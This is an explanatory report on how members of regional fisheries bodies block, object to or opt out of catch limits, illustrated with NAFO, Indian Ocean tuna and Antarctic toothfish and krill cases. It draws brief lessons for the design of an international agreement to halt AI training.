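# Objection and opt-out procedures in regional fisheries bodies, and what they imply for an automatic halt on AI training

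## What are regional fisheries bodies, and what do their catch limits bind states to?

A regional fisheries body is an organisation of states that adopts binding rules for fishing in a particular sea area. Lawyers call it a regional fisheries management organisation, or RFMO. Its members are usually the region's coastal states and more distant states whose fleets fish there. Its rules, called measures, include catch limits, closed areas and seasons, and restrictions on fishing gear. Many of these bodies let a member reject a measure after it has been adopted, and others let a single member prevent its adoption. Anyone drafting an international agreement under which AI training must stop at an agreed trigger will have to decide whether to allow similar opt-outs, and states have decades of experience with them in fisheries.

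### The high seas and the shared stock

A coastal state controls fishing in its exclusive economic zone, which extends out to 200 nautical miles from its shore. The high seas lie beyond that line and make up about 61 per cent of the ocean. No state owns the fish there. Vessels of every state may catch them, though states have a duty to cooperate in conserving them. The state that registered a vessel, called its flag state, has the main authority over it on the high seas. A catch limit is therefore an obligation between governments. It requires the flag state to keep its vessels' combined catch within the limit, but does not bind a trawler's captain directly.

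Fish cross these lines. A straddling stock, such as the Greenland halibut off Newfoundland, lives partly in a coastal state's zone and partly on the high seas next to it. Highly migratory fish, such as tuna and swordfish, travel through many zones and across whole oceans. In both cases, one state's catch reduces what the others can take, and no state can protect the stock alone.

Restraint is hard because a state that overfishes keeps the whole gain but shares the loss. Suppose ten states share a stock equally, and one takes 1,000 tonnes more than its share of the sustainable catch, which is the amount the stock can replace by growth and breeding. That state sells all 1,000 tonnes. If the missing fish later reduce the fishery's total catch by 5,000 tonnes, the loss is spread across all ten states, and the one that overfished loses only 500 tonnes. It still comes out ahead. Every state has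 the same incentive, and each does best if it fishes freely while the others observe the limit.

Northeast Atlantic mackerel has followed this pattern. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), a scientific organisation that advises governments on North Atlantic stocks, recommended a 70 per cent cut in the catch for 2026, from 576,968 tonnes to 174,357. Saving Seafood (2025) attributed the years of overfishing behind that advice to continuous disagreements among the states involved. World Fishing's *NEAFC fails to reach deal on mackerel and blue whiting* (2025) reported that the regional body, the North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission (NEAFC), ended its annual meeting on 14 November 2025 without agreed allocations for either stock, though it adopted measures for redfish, herring and haddock. Perishable News' *The European Commission Welcomes NEAFC Measures on Mackerel*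 (2026) reported that by June 2026 NEAFC had adopted mackerel measures, which the European Union, the United Kingdom and Iceland had decided to apply in their own waters as well. The three also closed their ports to Russian vessels carrying mackerel above the agreed limit.

### One catch limit through a year

For example, the Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization (NAFO) manages cod on the Flemish Cap, a fishing bank east of Newfoundland and outside Canada's zone. NAFO calls this stock "cod in Division 3M".

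NAFO's Scientific Council meets in June, and its recommendations are the basis for the coming year's catch limits, as the Russian fisheries institute VNIRO (2026) explained after the most recent meeting. For 2026 the council advised a cod catch of no more than 15,360 tonnes. It calculated that this catch would give the stock a better than even chance of staying in what NAFO calls the healthy zone, with a 1 per cent risk of exceeding the agreed maximum fishing rate. Such advice is not binding. In most regional bodies a commission of government delegates decides, usually with one vote for each member, and FAO, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, observed in a 2004 review that political motives can enter at that stage.

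The commission sets a total allowable catch, which is the most that all members together may take, and an allocation, which divides that total into national quotas. At its September 2025 meeting, NAFO's commission set the total for Flemish Cap cod at the advised 15,360 tonnes and closed the directed fishery from January to March 2026. The quota table in NAFO (2025) divides the total as follows.

| Member | Share of the total (%) | Quota for 2026 (tonnes) |
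|---|---|---|
| European Union | 47.71 | 7,328.35 |
| Denmark (for the Faroe Islands and Greenland) | 22.35 | 3,433 |
| United Kingdom | 9.32 | 1,431.6 |
| Norway | 9.25 | 1,420.8 |
| Russia | 6.47 | 993.8 |
| Cuba | 3.70 | 568.3 |
| Canada | 0.80 | 122.9 |
| Others | 0.40 | 61.3 |

These percentages come from the 1998 quota table and outlasted a moratorium that NAFO declared on this cod in 1999. Shares tend to be harder to negotiate than totals, because one state's gain is another's loss, and a total without shares restrains very little. The members of ICCAT, the Atlantic tuna commission, have a total allowable catch for yellowfin tuna, but in November 2026 they again failed to agree on how to divide it. Bylett (2026) reported in *Still no agreement for yellowfin tun allocation* that catches had consistently exceeded that total for 12 years.

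Adopted measures take effect after a delay. In the bodies that FAO reviewed, the minimum was usually sixty days after notification, and one body required six months. The delay gives governments time to change their domestic rules or to object. In most of these bodies, a member that objects is not bound by the measure.

After the wait, each member is responsible for enforcement. The European Union turns its quotas into law by Council regulation. The Council of the European Union's *Notice of Meeting and Provisional Agenda* (2026) lists one of these, Regulation (EU) 2026/249, for discussion and amendment in October 2026. Under the Fish Stocks Agreement (United Nations, 1995), a treaty on straddling and highly migratory stocks, a flag state must license its vessels for the high seas and prohibit unlicensed fishing. It must also require vessels to report their positions and catches, and check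 those reports through observers, inspections or landing records. When a vessel breaks a measure, the flag state must investigate and impose penalties heavy enough to remove the profit. Inspectors from other states that are party to the treaty may board the vessel, but the flag state, whose fleet gained from the violation, keeps the main duty to punish it.

### Triggers agreed in advance

Fisheries managers have tried to take some of the bargaining out of this cycle. A reference point is an estimated value, such as a minimum weight of spawning fish, that scientists derive by an agreed procedure. Annex II of the United Nations text distinguishes limit reference points, which mark the edge of safe fishing, from target reference points, which describe the state that managers want. Under the same annex, states must use reference points "to trigger pre-agreed conservation and management action".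 A harvest control rule turns them into a formula. In one common version the permitted fishing rate is

F = F_target × min(1, B / B_trigger),

where B is the estimated spawning stock and B_trigger is the level below which fishing must slow. If the trigger level is 100,000 tonnes and the estimate is 80,000, the permitted rate falls by a fifth. Advice can move sharply when a stock crosses such a line. ICES more than doubled its mackerel advice for 2027, to just under 352,000 tonnes, because the spawning stock was back above the precautionary limit, according to Jonassen (2026), in *North Atlantic Mackerel Catch Advice More Than Doubles*.

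The formula's result is still usually only a proposal. NAFO adopted a procedure of this kind for Greenland halibut in 2024, and for 2026 it yielded 14,729 tonnes. The Scientific Council first had to consider whether gaps in a Spanish survey made the procedure unusable that year, and concluded that they did not. The commission then had to agree on the figure, which it did at its September meeting. If the delegates had decided otherwise, the formula's result would not have bound any member.

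The scientists estimated a 42 per cent risk that one redfish stock had been below its limit reference point in 2023, and a 62 per cent risk that another had been below it in 2024. In line with NAFO's own precautionary approach, they advised no directed fishing on either stock, but NAFO set catch limits of 6,000 and 8,000 tonnes. Such departures are not the general rule. At the same meeting, NAFO followed the scientists' advice to keep its moratorium on cod in a neighbouring area. Departures can also be smaller, as when Norway and Russia, which jointly manage cod in the Barents Sea, cut the limit for 2026 by 16 per cent to 285,000 tonnes although Norwegian scientists had recommended a 21 per cent cut, according to Fry Magazine's *Barents Sea cod quota cut by 16% for 2026* (2025).

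A few arrangements are closer to automatic. FAO described a body that decides by unanimity and may authorise its director in advance to close a fishery. Once he determines that the catch has reached a stated level, he notifies the members, and the closure follows two weeks later. The governments have already made the political decision and don't need to make another. NAFO's rule for skates is much weaker. If catches pass 4,500 tonnes in 2026, the members are to adopt further restrictions, so the trigger only leads to another negotiation. In the ordinary yearly cycle, a member gets a new chance to avoid being bound each time the body must adopt a limit, even if the members have agreed on a precise formula for setting it.

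### What the Fish Stocks Agreement requires

The Fish Stocks Agreement requires states to cooperate through regional fisheries bodies. Under Article 8, a state that fishes a regulated stock on the high seas must join the responsible body or agree to apply its measures, and only states that do one or the other may have access to the stock. Article 17 forbids a state that does neither from authorising its vessels to fish that stock. These duties bind only states that have joined the treaty, though members of a regional body must also take lawful steps to deter outsiders' vessels from undermining its measures.

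The treaty also requires states to take a precautionary approach. They must be more cautious when information is uncertain, and under Article 6 they may not postpone measures because scientific information is inadequate. If a stock passes a reference point, they must "without delay" take the action they had already chosen.

The Fish Stocks Agreement is much looser on procedure. Article 10(j) obliges states to agree on decision-making procedures that "facilitate the adoption of conservation and management measures in ...", but it does not choose between voting and consensus. FAO read this duty as also requiring that scientific bodies have clear timetables, that measures enter into force within a suitable period, and that any objection procedure be consistent with timeliness and effectiveness. *Provisions for nullification of conservation and management measures in RFMO objection procedures*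 (Schatz, 2024) confirmed that no rule forbids objections outright. It is somewhat odd that Article 42 prohibits states from making any reservation or exception when they join the agreement, while the agreement directs them to regional bodies where many of them may exempt themselves from individual measures.

### Three exits

A state that opposes a proposed limit can try to block its adoption. If the body requires consensus, which Schatz defines as the absence of any formal objection when the body takes the decision, a single member can block the limit. If the body votes, opponents need enough votes to deny the required majority. A blocked limit binds nobody, and members continue to fish under any existing rule, or under none.

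A member can opt out of a measure after it is adopted by giving formal notice within a fixed period. The measure then does not bind that member, though it normally still binds the others. The member keeps its seat and its vote. It also keeps its access to the stock, at least on the wording of Article 8, which bases access on membership.

A state's remaining option is to leave the organisation, which NAFO's convention allows under Article XXIV ("Denunciation"). A state that leaves is freed from all of the body's measures at once, but it loses its say in later decisions and, if it belongs to the Fish Stocks Agreement, its lawful access to the fish. Russia left another marine organisation, ICES, a year after announcing its withdrawal in December 2024. ICES gives scientific advice and does not manage fisheries, so Russia gave up no quota. *Joint Russian Norwegian Arctic Fisheries Working Group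 (JRN-AFWG) Report 2026* (Howell, Aune and colleagues, 2026) explains that Norwegian and Russian scientists have continued to assess the shared Barents Sea stocks together, using the harvest control rules already agreed.

The ways a member can avoid being bound depend largely on how its regional body makes decisions. Schatz counts 16 bodies within the scope of the Fish Stocks Agreement, of which 8 require consensus and 8 allow majority votes. Objection procedures are found mostly in bodies that vote, because they protect members that lose a vote and because some fishing states would not have joined a body that could bind them against their will. For catch limits, consensus is slightly more common, because the Western and Central Pacific tuna commission, which counts as a majority body since it votes on most measures, requires consensus for total allowable catches and their allocation. The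 table sorts the bodies by the rule that applies to catch limits.

| How the body adopts a catch limit | Objection afterwards? | Bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | No | Southern bluefin tuna; Eastern Pacific tuna; Western and Central Pacific tuna; Central Arctic Ocean; Central Bering Sea pollock; Norwegian–Russian commission; Southern Indian Ocean |
| Consensus | Yes | Antarctic; South East Atlantic |
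| Two-thirds or three-quarters majority | Yes | Atlantic tuna; Indian Ocean tuna; Mediterranean; Northwest Atlantic; Northeast Atlantic; North Pacific; South Pacific |

All 16 bodies therefore give a member state some way to block or contest a catch limit. Nine let any member block the limit. The other seven can outvote a member but let it object afterwards, although some attach conditions or submit the objection to review.

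## How does a member lawfully opt out of an adopted limit?

In its simplest form, an objection is a letter that a member sends to the regional body's secretariat before a deadline. Under an unrestricted procedure, the member does not have to give reasons, offer a substitute rule or get approval. The commissions for the Northeast Atlantic, Atlantic tunas and Indian Ocean tuna all have such procedures. NAFO's procedure has a similar timetable, but its members have had to explain their objections since 2017.

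### From notification to entry into force

The objection period starts when the secretariat sends the adopted measure to the members. NAFO's executive secretary must do so within five working days. IOTC (2015), a circular dated 13 May 2015, sent members of the Indian Ocean Tuna Commission eleven measures twelve days after the session that adopted them ended. The measures were to become binding 120 days after the circular, on 10 September. Atlantic tuna measures take longer to enter into force. ICCAT (2013) recorded that the commission sent out the measures from its November 2012 meeting on 10 December, and that they entered into force on 10 June 2013.

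If nobody objects in time, the measure binds every member. If a member does object, the secretariat immediately notifies the others, who get extra time to object too. The measure stays on hold for every member until that time runs out. The periods in the table come from each body's founding treaty, including the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Convention on Future Multilateral Cooperation in North-East Atlantic Fisheries* (2019) and the United Nations' *International Convention for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas* (1969).

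| Body | First period | Extension after a first objection | When a withdrawn objection ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northeast Atlantic | 50 days | 40 days from notice of the objection, then a final 40 if another member objects | Within 70 days |
| Northwest Atlantic | 60 days | 20 more days, or 15 days from notice of a further objection if that is later | On withdrawal |
| Indian Ocean tuna | 120 days | 60 more days | On withdrawal |
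| Atlantic tunas | 6 months | 60 more days, or 45 days from notice of a further objection if that is later | On withdrawal |

Objections can delay a measure for months. In the Northeast Atlantic, a measure cannot enter into force until 30 days after the last objection period closes, so two rounds of extension can delay it for about 160 days. The Atlantic tuna treaty adds a step when fewer than a quarter of the members have objected. The commission tells the objectors that their objections have no effect, and they then have 60 days to reaffirm them. A member that reaffirms is exempt, so the step seems mainly to give members a chance to reconsider. With every extension used, close to a year can pass between notification and entry into force. *Decision-making in Regional Fishery Bodies or Arrangements* (Swan 2004), a review for FAO, put the longest wait at between about 100 days and eight months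 or more, depending on the body. Such a delay is a nuisance for a yearly quota, but it would defeat a rule meant to stop an activity at once.

Only members can object. States that cooperate with a body without joining it promise to apply its measures but cannot opt out of them, which Schatz calls curious and inequitable. Bodies differ on whether members that owe contributions can still object. NAFO and the Northeast Atlantic commission suspend both the vote and the right to object after two years of arrears. The Indian Ocean treaty removes only the vote, and in 2023 the secretariat accepted an objection from Yemen, which had lost its vote over unpaid contributions.

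The objecting member alone decides whether and when to withdraw its objection, and once it does, the measure binds it like everyone else. Under an unrestricted procedure, an objection to a measure with no end date can therefore last as long as the measure does. Yemen and Somalia both withdrew their objections before the deadline.

NAFO and the Northeast Atlantic commission also let members opt out later. Once a measure has been in force for a year, any member may give notice that it no longer accepts the measure, which stops binding that member a year after the notice. Other members can then leave much faster. Their notice takes effect on the day the secretary receives it in NAFO, and after 30 days in the Northeast Atlantic commission. Even a member that let the objection period pass is therefore committed for only about two years.

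### Why one objection can bring others

The extension exists to keep competition fair. If a limit on a type of net applies to two fleets and one government objects on the last permitted day, its boats can keep using the net while the other fleet has to buy new gear. Without extra time, the second government could not object in response. An earlier Northwest Atlantic treaty, reprinted by the Marine Mammal Commission, a US agency, also allowed six months for a first objection and then another sixty days for the other members.

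The same extra time lets objections spread. Each new objection increases the advantage of the states not bound by the measure and reduces the benefit to those that still are, so a government that accepted the limit in September may want to opt out in December. Schatz describes this as a chain reaction and notes that it can lead even members that voted for the measure to object.

A member can object to a limit even if it voted for it, because the treaties give every member the right to object. It may do so after a rival objects, since members usually vote yes on the understanding that everyone will observe the limit. A government may also decide that its delegates exceeded their instructions, or its officials may study the text at home and find that they cannot implement it. In the Antarctic and South East Atlantic bodies, which decide by consensus, even a member that let the decision pass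 can object later on such grounds.

Extensions of the objection period have to end at some point, so other members cannot respond to the last objection. The Indian Ocean body allows one 60-day extension, so a government that objects just before it ends leaves its competitors no time to respond. The second extension in the Northeast Atlantic only postpones this problem.

In the Indian Ocean, India alone objected to the 2019 plan for rebuilding the yellowfin tuna stock. When the commission replaced that plan in 2021, India objected again, as did five other members. The commission's lists don't include the dates of these objections or the reasons for them, so it is unclear whether the others were reacting to India or disliked the new plan.

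### An invented example

Suppose a five-member body uses NAFO's timetable, and a standing measure caps the catch of one stock at 80,000 tonnes. Scientists advise a cut. On 24 September 2027, the commission votes four to one to lower the limit to 50,000 tonnes from the start of 2028 and keep each member's percentage share the same.

The secretary sends out the measure on 1 October. Without objections it would become binding on 30 November. Member B, which voted against it, objects on 25 November, and this gives the others until 20 December. Member C voted for the cut on the assumption that B would share it. It objects on 18 December, and the secretary notifies the rest on the same day. They now have 15 days from that notice, until 2 January 2028. Nobody else objects, and the new limit then binds A, D and E. (A third objection would have made a majority and cancelled the limit for everyone.)

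| Member | Share (%) | Old quota (tonnes) | New quota (tonnes) | Lawful catch after the objections (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 32,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| B | 24 | 19,200 | 12,000 | 19,200 |
| C | 20 | 16,000 | 10,000 | 16,000 |
| D | 10 | 8,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| E | 6 | 4,800 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Total | 100 | 80,000 | 50,000 | 63,200 |

Because of two objections, the members can now lawfully take 63,200 tonnes, about 26 per cent more than the limit they adopted. This reverses 44 per cent of the planned cut.

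C's change of mind is understandable. Its cut of 6,000 tonnes was part of a joint reduction of 30,000. B's objection shrank that reduction to 22,800 tonnes, and B's boats would have sold an extra 7,200 tonnes in the same markets. C did not have to object, since the smaller reduction might still have rebuilt the stock, though more slowly. But A, D and E now face the same choice on worse terms than C did.

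If B withdraws its objection on 1 March 2028, the new limit binds B from that day. C's objection stands until C withdraws it.

### Which rules still bind the objector

B and C fell back on their old quotas because the older measure had no end date. This is the official position in the Indian Ocean, where FAO's legal office advised the tuna commission that each of its resolutions stands on its own, so a member that objects to a new resolution remains subject to the older one that the new one was meant to replace. IOTC (2026), the secretariat's latest review of objections, applies this advice case by case, with some untidy results.

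Members are under three different plans for yellowfin tuna. India has objected to both the 2019 and 2021 versions, so the 2018 plan still binds it. Iran, Madagascar, Oman and Somalia objected only to the 2021 version and remain under the 2019 plan, while the 2021 plan applies to everyone else. IOTC (2022) also listed Indonesia as objecting only to the 2021 version, but the 2026 list omits it, which suggests that Indonesia has withdrawn its objection.

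A 2025 resolution on sharks replaced five older ones for most members. India and Somalia objected, so Somalia remains bound by all five older resolutions and India by four, since it had already objected to the fifth in 2013. An inspector checking a vessel in the Indian Ocean therefore needs to know its flag to know which rules apply.

When a member opts out of a new limit, how far it is still restricted depends on the older rule. India and Somalia objected to the 2025 catch limits for bigeye tuna, and the 2023 limits still bind them. When India, Somalia and South Korea objected to the 2025 limits for skipjack, the secretariat recorded that the resolution did not bind them but named no earlier one that did. A member that objects to the first limit ever set for a stock, or to a yearly quota whose predecessor has expired, may have no regional limit. According to openparliament.ca, a witness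 told a Canadian parliamentary committee that under NAFO's former convention an objecting party could set its own quota and then follow or ignore it.

An objection also covers only the measure it was made against. If the body later replaces that measure, the new one binds the objector unless it objects again. India objected in 2013 to rules on recording catches and registering vessels, but the later versions of both bind it. A commission can therefore reduce the number of exempt members by adopting a new measure that most of the objectors can accept, though that measure may be weaker.

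### Duties that survive an objection

A state that objects to a limit is still bound by the rest of international fisheries law. ICCAT (2012), a resolution of the Atlantic tuna commission, expressed concern that objections had increased and recalled that an objecting member must still cooperate in pursuing the convention's aims. Objecting states that are parties to the Fish Stocks Agreement (United Nations, 1995) have more specific duties. They must apply the precautionary approach, prevent overfishing, and collect and share catch data. Article 18 also requires them to ensure that their vessels comply with regional measures and do nothing that undermines those measures' effectiveness.

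Read literally, Article 18 leaves an objector little room to depart from a measure. The objecting government can reply that the article's duty covers only measures that bind it. Schatz takes a middle view, in which a valid objection lets the member disregard the measure under the regional body's own rules, but its later conduct may still violate the wider treaty, for instance if its fishing ignores the precautionary approach.

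Proving a violation would be hard. If the quota of 12,000 tonnes were binding, member B's catch of 19,200 tonnes would be a plain breach. Once B has objected, another state would have to show that 19,200 tonnes is more than a cautious government would allow, and the treaty does not specify that amount. Article 34 of the Fish Stocks Agreement forbids parties to abuse the rights recognised in that agreement, but an objector could argue that this does not cover the right to object, which comes from the regional body's treaty.

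Article 30 of the Fish Stocks Agreement lets parties use the compulsory dispute procedures of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea against one another, including for disputes about a regional fisheries treaty. A court may order provisional measures to prevent damage to a stock before it decides the case. But both states must be parties to the agreement, one must be willing to sue the other, and a one-year quota may well expire before the court rules. The court must also apply the regional treaty, which contains the right to object. Article 32 carries over an exception from the Convention that lets a coastal state refuse binding settlement of disputes about its rights over fish in its own zone.

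Landing bans and trade measures can work faster than going to court. Article 23 allows states to ban landings of fish once it is established that a vessel caught them in a way that undermines high-seas measures. NAFO's convention lets its commission develop procedures for trade measures against a flag state whose vessels fish in this way. As with Article 18, it is open to argument whether either power covers fishing under a lawful objection.

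### Why states wanted the right, and the reply

States generally accept only the international obligations they have consented to. Guggisberg, a fellow of the Nereus fisheries research programme, traces opt-outs to this principle. Majority voting weakens it, because a state that joins agrees in advance to rules it may later oppose. An objection procedure lets the state decide whether to consent to each measure.

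For a long time, a state with a distant-water fleet could stay out of a regional body and still fish the high seas, subject to a general duty to cooperate. Founding members who wanted both majority voting and those states inside the organisation had to give them a reason to join, so they offered the right to object. A member that accepts nine measures out of ten does more to protect a fish stock than an outsider that accepts none. FAO's 2004 review made a similar point about individual decisions, noting that objections may weaken or delay measures but may also avoid a complete failure to agree.

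The Fish Stocks Agreement weakened the case for offering states a right to object as an incentive to join a regional body. Under the agreement's rule on access, a party can no longer threaten to stay outside the body's rules and fish the stock anyway.

This reply is convincing for states that have joined the Fish Stocks Agreement, but it doesn't apply to others, and any state that has joined may leave on a year's notice. It also addresses the threat to stay out but not what a reluctant state might demand after joining. Governments that cannot object may insist on consensus instead, or hold out for a weaker limit before the vote. States also still want the right to object. The recent UN agreement on biodiversity beyond national jurisdiction includes an objection procedure, even though its negotiators had decades of fisheries experience to draw on.

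### How the main bodies compare

The table follows Schatz's comparison of the treaties, with the voting rule for Atlantic tunas taken from the convention itself.

| Body | How it adopts a catch limit | Objection allowed? | Reasons required? | Review of the objection? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian Ocean tuna | Two-thirds majority | Yes | No | No |
| Atlantic tunas | Two-thirds, or a simple majority if a specialist panel proposed the limit | Yes | No, only requested | No |
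| Northeast Atlantic | Two-thirds majority | Yes | No | No |
| Mediterranean | Two-thirds majority | Yes | Yes | No |
| Northwest Atlantic | Two-thirds majority if consensus fails | Yes | Yes | Optional panel, not binding |
| North Pacific | Two-thirds majority | Yes | Yes | By the commission, with outside experts |
| South Pacific | Three-quarters majority | Yes | Yes | Automatic panel |
| Antarctic | Consensus | Yes | No | No |
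| South East Atlantic | Consensus | Yes | Yes | Optional panel, interim measures only |
| Western and Central Pacific tuna | Consensus | No | – | A member can ask a panel to review the measure itself |
| Eastern Pacific tuna; southern bluefin tuna | Consensus | No | – | – |

A duty to give reasons for an objection does little if nobody examines them, because a member can write almost anything. Schatz regards such duties as close to a formality in law, though they may have political effects. The 2012 resolution of the Atlantic tuna commission (ICCAT) is weaker still because it is not binding. Under it, objectors "should" give their reasons, describe the conservation measures they will adopt instead and report on them at each later meeting. A 2019 amendment would make the reasons and the alternative measures treaty obligations, but three-quarters of the parties, or roughly forty states, must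 accept it first. ICCAT lists ten acceptances, most recently Panama's in December 2025.

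## How can one member stop a limit when decisions need consensus?

Where a body decides by consensus, one member can defeat a proposed limit by formally opposing it at the meeting. Unlike an objection, this veto blocks the limit for every member, including those that wanted it.

If one member blocks a new limit, a default applies because the members have made no decision. The old limit may continue, it may lapse, or the permitted catch may fall to zero.

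### Who gains from a refusal

The invented five-member body had a standing limit of 80,000 tonnes and wanted to cut it to 50,000. It decided by vote, so an objection by member B alone would have raised the lawful catch from 50,000 to 57,200 tonnes. If the body had needed consensus, B could have blocked the cut altogether, which would have led to one of three results.

| Default if members do not agree | Lawful catch by all members | What B gets by refusing |
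|---|---|---|
| The old limit continues | 80,000 tonnes | Its old quota of 19,200 tonnes instead of 12,000 |
| The old limit lapses | No regional limit | Whatever its own government permits |
| The limit becomes zero | None | Nothing, instead of 12,000 tonnes |

Under the first two defaults, B does better by refusing the cut. Under the third, B loses its whole quota if it refuses, so it has a strong reason to accept. But a zero default also lets a member with no boats in the fishery close it for everyone without losing any catch of its own.

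The Commission for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources (CCAMLR) has had all three defaults in recent years. Its members, 26 states and the European Union, meet each October in Hobart, Australia. In the disputes below, members refused to agree to a measure before it was adopted, rather than objecting to it afterward.

### Toothfish around South Georgia

Boats have fished for Patagonian toothfish since 1985 around South Georgia, an island that the United Kingdom administers and Argentina claims. CCAMLR limited the catch there to 2,327 tonnes in the 2020/21 season, under a measure that would lapse on 30 November 2021 unless the members renewed it.

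The scientists' model estimated the spawning stock in 2021 at 47 per cent of its unfished size, with an uncertainty range of 43 to 53 per cent. CCAMLR's decision rules, which convert such an estimate into a catch, allowed removals of 2,153 tonnes. Adjusting for fish that predators take off the lines reduced the advised limit to 2,072 tonnes a year for two seasons, 11 per cent below the old one. According to the report of CCAMLR's Scientific Committee, the members agreed that the scientists had applied the rules correctly. Only Russia thought the result was not cautious enough, and it wanted the fishery closed.

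Russia argued that since 2008/09 the boats had depended on toothfish shorter than a metre, many of them immature, and that the stock was shrinking as a result. Other scientists answered that Russia had drawn its data from various sources without standardising them. They also expected any fished stock to lose some of its largest fish, and had found similar shares of immature fish in CCAMLR's other toothfish fisheries. A Russian scientist accepted that the same rules worked in those fisheries, and the commission set limits for them at the same meeting.

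At the commission, New Zealand listed several ways forward, including an independent review of the Russian paper. It said scientists had rerun the assessment overnight, more cautiously, and got much the same figures. The British delegation called Russia's refusal political. It said Russia had accepted the limit in 2019 only after using its consent as leverage for other aims, and now wanted to close fisheries it took no part in. Russia replied that the others had ignored its earlier proposals for a 500-tonne limit, restrictions on fish size and depth, and an international survey. The United States, the European Union, Australia and South Korea supported the scientific advice, according to CCAMLR's report of the meeting.

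The members did not agree on a limit, and the measure lapsed. The United Kingdom said that no one had ever completely blocked an established fishery before in CCAMLR's 40 years. Russia did not get the closure it wanted either, because closing the fishery also needed consensus.

Boats continued to catch toothfish around South Georgia in 2022, 2023 and 2024 with no CCAMLR measure in force for the fishery, according to CCAMLR's preliminary report of its 2024 meeting. Members disagreed about whether fishing was allowed without one. Argentina had said in 2021 that only CCAMLR's rules applied in these waters and that any unilateral British measures were illegal. In 2024 it said that a new measure would "enable the fishing" and end a compliance problem. Russia's scientific representative called the catch records "illegal fishing data". The United Kingdom replied that CCAMLR's compliance committee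 had never agreed that the fishing was illegal, and that the catch data met the standards of the lapsed measure.

In 2021, CCAMLR's members could not agree to allow fishing in Division 58.4.1, a toothfish area off East Antarctica, and adopted a measure explicitly prohibiting it for the season. One member's refusal therefore kept the area closed. In 2025, an association of toothfish companies complained that a single member's refusal had prevented research there since 2018.

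More evidence has not resolved the South Georgia dispute. An independent review in 2023 found that the stock assessment matched global best practice. Russia, which did not take part, pointed out that the reviewers had also called for data gathered independently of the fishing fleet. In 2024 the Scientific Committee concluded that blocking the fishery had no scientific basis. Most members supported a limit of 2,062 tonnes, but Russia again refused. The 2025 meeting also ended without a limit.

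The advised catch barely changed between 2021 and 2024, which suggests that fishing without an agreed limit had not yet done the stock much harm. The governments whose boats were fishing may deserve much of the credit, since CCAMLR no longer had a limit to restrain them.

### The krill trigger

Antarctic krill are small crustaceans that whales, penguins and seals eat. The main fishery is in Area 48, which includes the Antarctic Peninsula and the island groups to its north-east. Until 2024, two measures with different defaults controlled the amount of krill that boats could catch there and where they could catch it.

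Conservation Measure 51-01 sets an overall krill catch limit of 5.61 million tonnes a season. But boats must stop at 620,000 tonnes, called the trigger level, until the members agree on how to divide the larger amount among smaller areas. The measure stays in force without yearly renewal. CCAMLR set the trigger level by adding up the highest past catches in each part of the area, not by estimating how much krill there is.

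In 1991 CCAMLR limited the catch to 1.5 million tonnes and specified that, if it passed a trigger level of 620,000 tonnes, the commission would agree on limits for smaller areas (CCAMLR, 2024). Reaching the trigger level therefore led to another negotiation and did not stop the fishery. In 2000 the members decided that the catch should not exceed the trigger level until they had divided up the area (CCAMLR, 2025). After that, a failure to agree kept the limit at 620,000 tonnes.

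The second measure, 51-07, spread the catch by dividing the trigger level among four subareas. CCAMLR adopted it in 2009 in response to a 2008 study, which had found that fishing concentrated in one place could do significant damage, Polar Journal reported. Vessels could take no more than 155,000 tonnes, a quarter of the trigger level, from Subarea 48.1, the waters around the Antarctic Peninsula. Unlike the trigger level, this division would expire if the members did not renew it.

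#### The area rule lapses

By 2024 the members had renewed the area rule for three years while they negotiated a replacement. Most favoured a package that would keep the rule for one more year and then allow higher catches in a three-year trial, provided that everyone also agreed to a protected area around the Peninsula. China saw no reason to make higher catches depend on a protected area. Russia considered the package scientifically and legally unjustified.

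When the package failed, the chair proposed renewing the area rule alone for one year. Russia noted that the rule itself did not set a catch limit, and China argued that the trigger level was precautionary enough without the rule. Members did not reach consensus and the rule expired, which even the association of krill companies called an undesirable outcome.

An objection is made by a named member, but it can be hard to establish who is responsible for a failed consensus. China maintained that nobody had requested the expiry, which followed from the measure's text. At the next year's meeting, Australia and the United States blamed "one Member" without naming it. The Maritime Executive's commentary *China and Russia threaten a fundamental principle of the Antarctic Treaty* held China and Russia responsible.

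#### The fishery closes

The boats reached the trigger level for the first time the following season, and the fishery closed on 1 August 2025. It would otherwise have stayed open until December, according to PBS's *Antarctica's krill fishery shut down after record catch triggers early closure* (2025). The closure did not need a new vote. The final catch exceeded the trigger level by 4,917 tonnes, or about 0.8 per cent.

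About 58 per cent of the catch, or roughly 362,000 tonnes, came from Subarea 48.1. That was more than double both the previous season's catch there and the lapsed limit. The Scientific Committee reported that this could not have happened under the old area rule, though sea ice and the movements of the krill may also have affected where boats fished. Voluntary restraint did not keep the catch within the old limit. Chile reported that its own industry left the subarea once the catch reached 155,000 tonnes. But other members noted that the krill companies' association had promised to follow the old area rule, and that this had not happened.

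#### Both sides refuse

At the 2025 meeting, Norway proposed almost doubling the permitted catch, to nearly 1.2 million tonnes, while the European Union and others wanted a new area rule. Neither proposal won consensus, according to Mongabay's *Antarctic conservation summit closes with stalemate on MPAs, krill fishing rules* (2025).

Many members would have accepted the old area rule as a stopgap, but China refused to go back to what it called an outdated path and denied that concentrated fishing had done any harm. New Zealand complained that one member would spread the catch only in return for large increases. On the other side, Chile and Australia would not allow the trigger level to rise without the protected area or other safeguards. In the last days, Norway drafted an interim measure and the United States drafted a non-binding resolution, but both failed. The American delegation said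 that none of the members liked the situation they were leaving in place.

CCAMLR's 2025 report records Australia telling the meeting that consensus was "about moving together, not a right of veto". In the same statement, Australia welcomed the refusal to raise the trigger level as evidence that CCAMLR was working. Australia had in effect used a veto itself, for a purpose that the Scientific Committee's advice supported.

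The same thing happened in 2026. The boats reached 620,000 tonnes on 12 August (ORCA, *Antarctic krill fishery closes early for second year running*, 2026), and the fishery closed more than three months before the end of the season. The October meeting again ended without revised krill rules or a new protected area (Heilprin, *Antarctic protection talks fail for 10th year amid krill fishing dispute*, 2026). But members agreed to hold an extra meeting before the 2027 session. *The Tide Is Turning* (2026), a campaign statement from Eco News, described that agreement and a new Chinese proposal for a protected area as signs of progress.

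The same members decided on the trigger level and the area rule, and both applied to the same boats. The trigger level survived because fishing beyond it required everyone's consent. Keeping the area rule required everyone's consent too, so that rule ended. An agreement to halt AI training would likewise have to specify whether the halt continues until the members agree to lift it or ends unless they agree to extend it.

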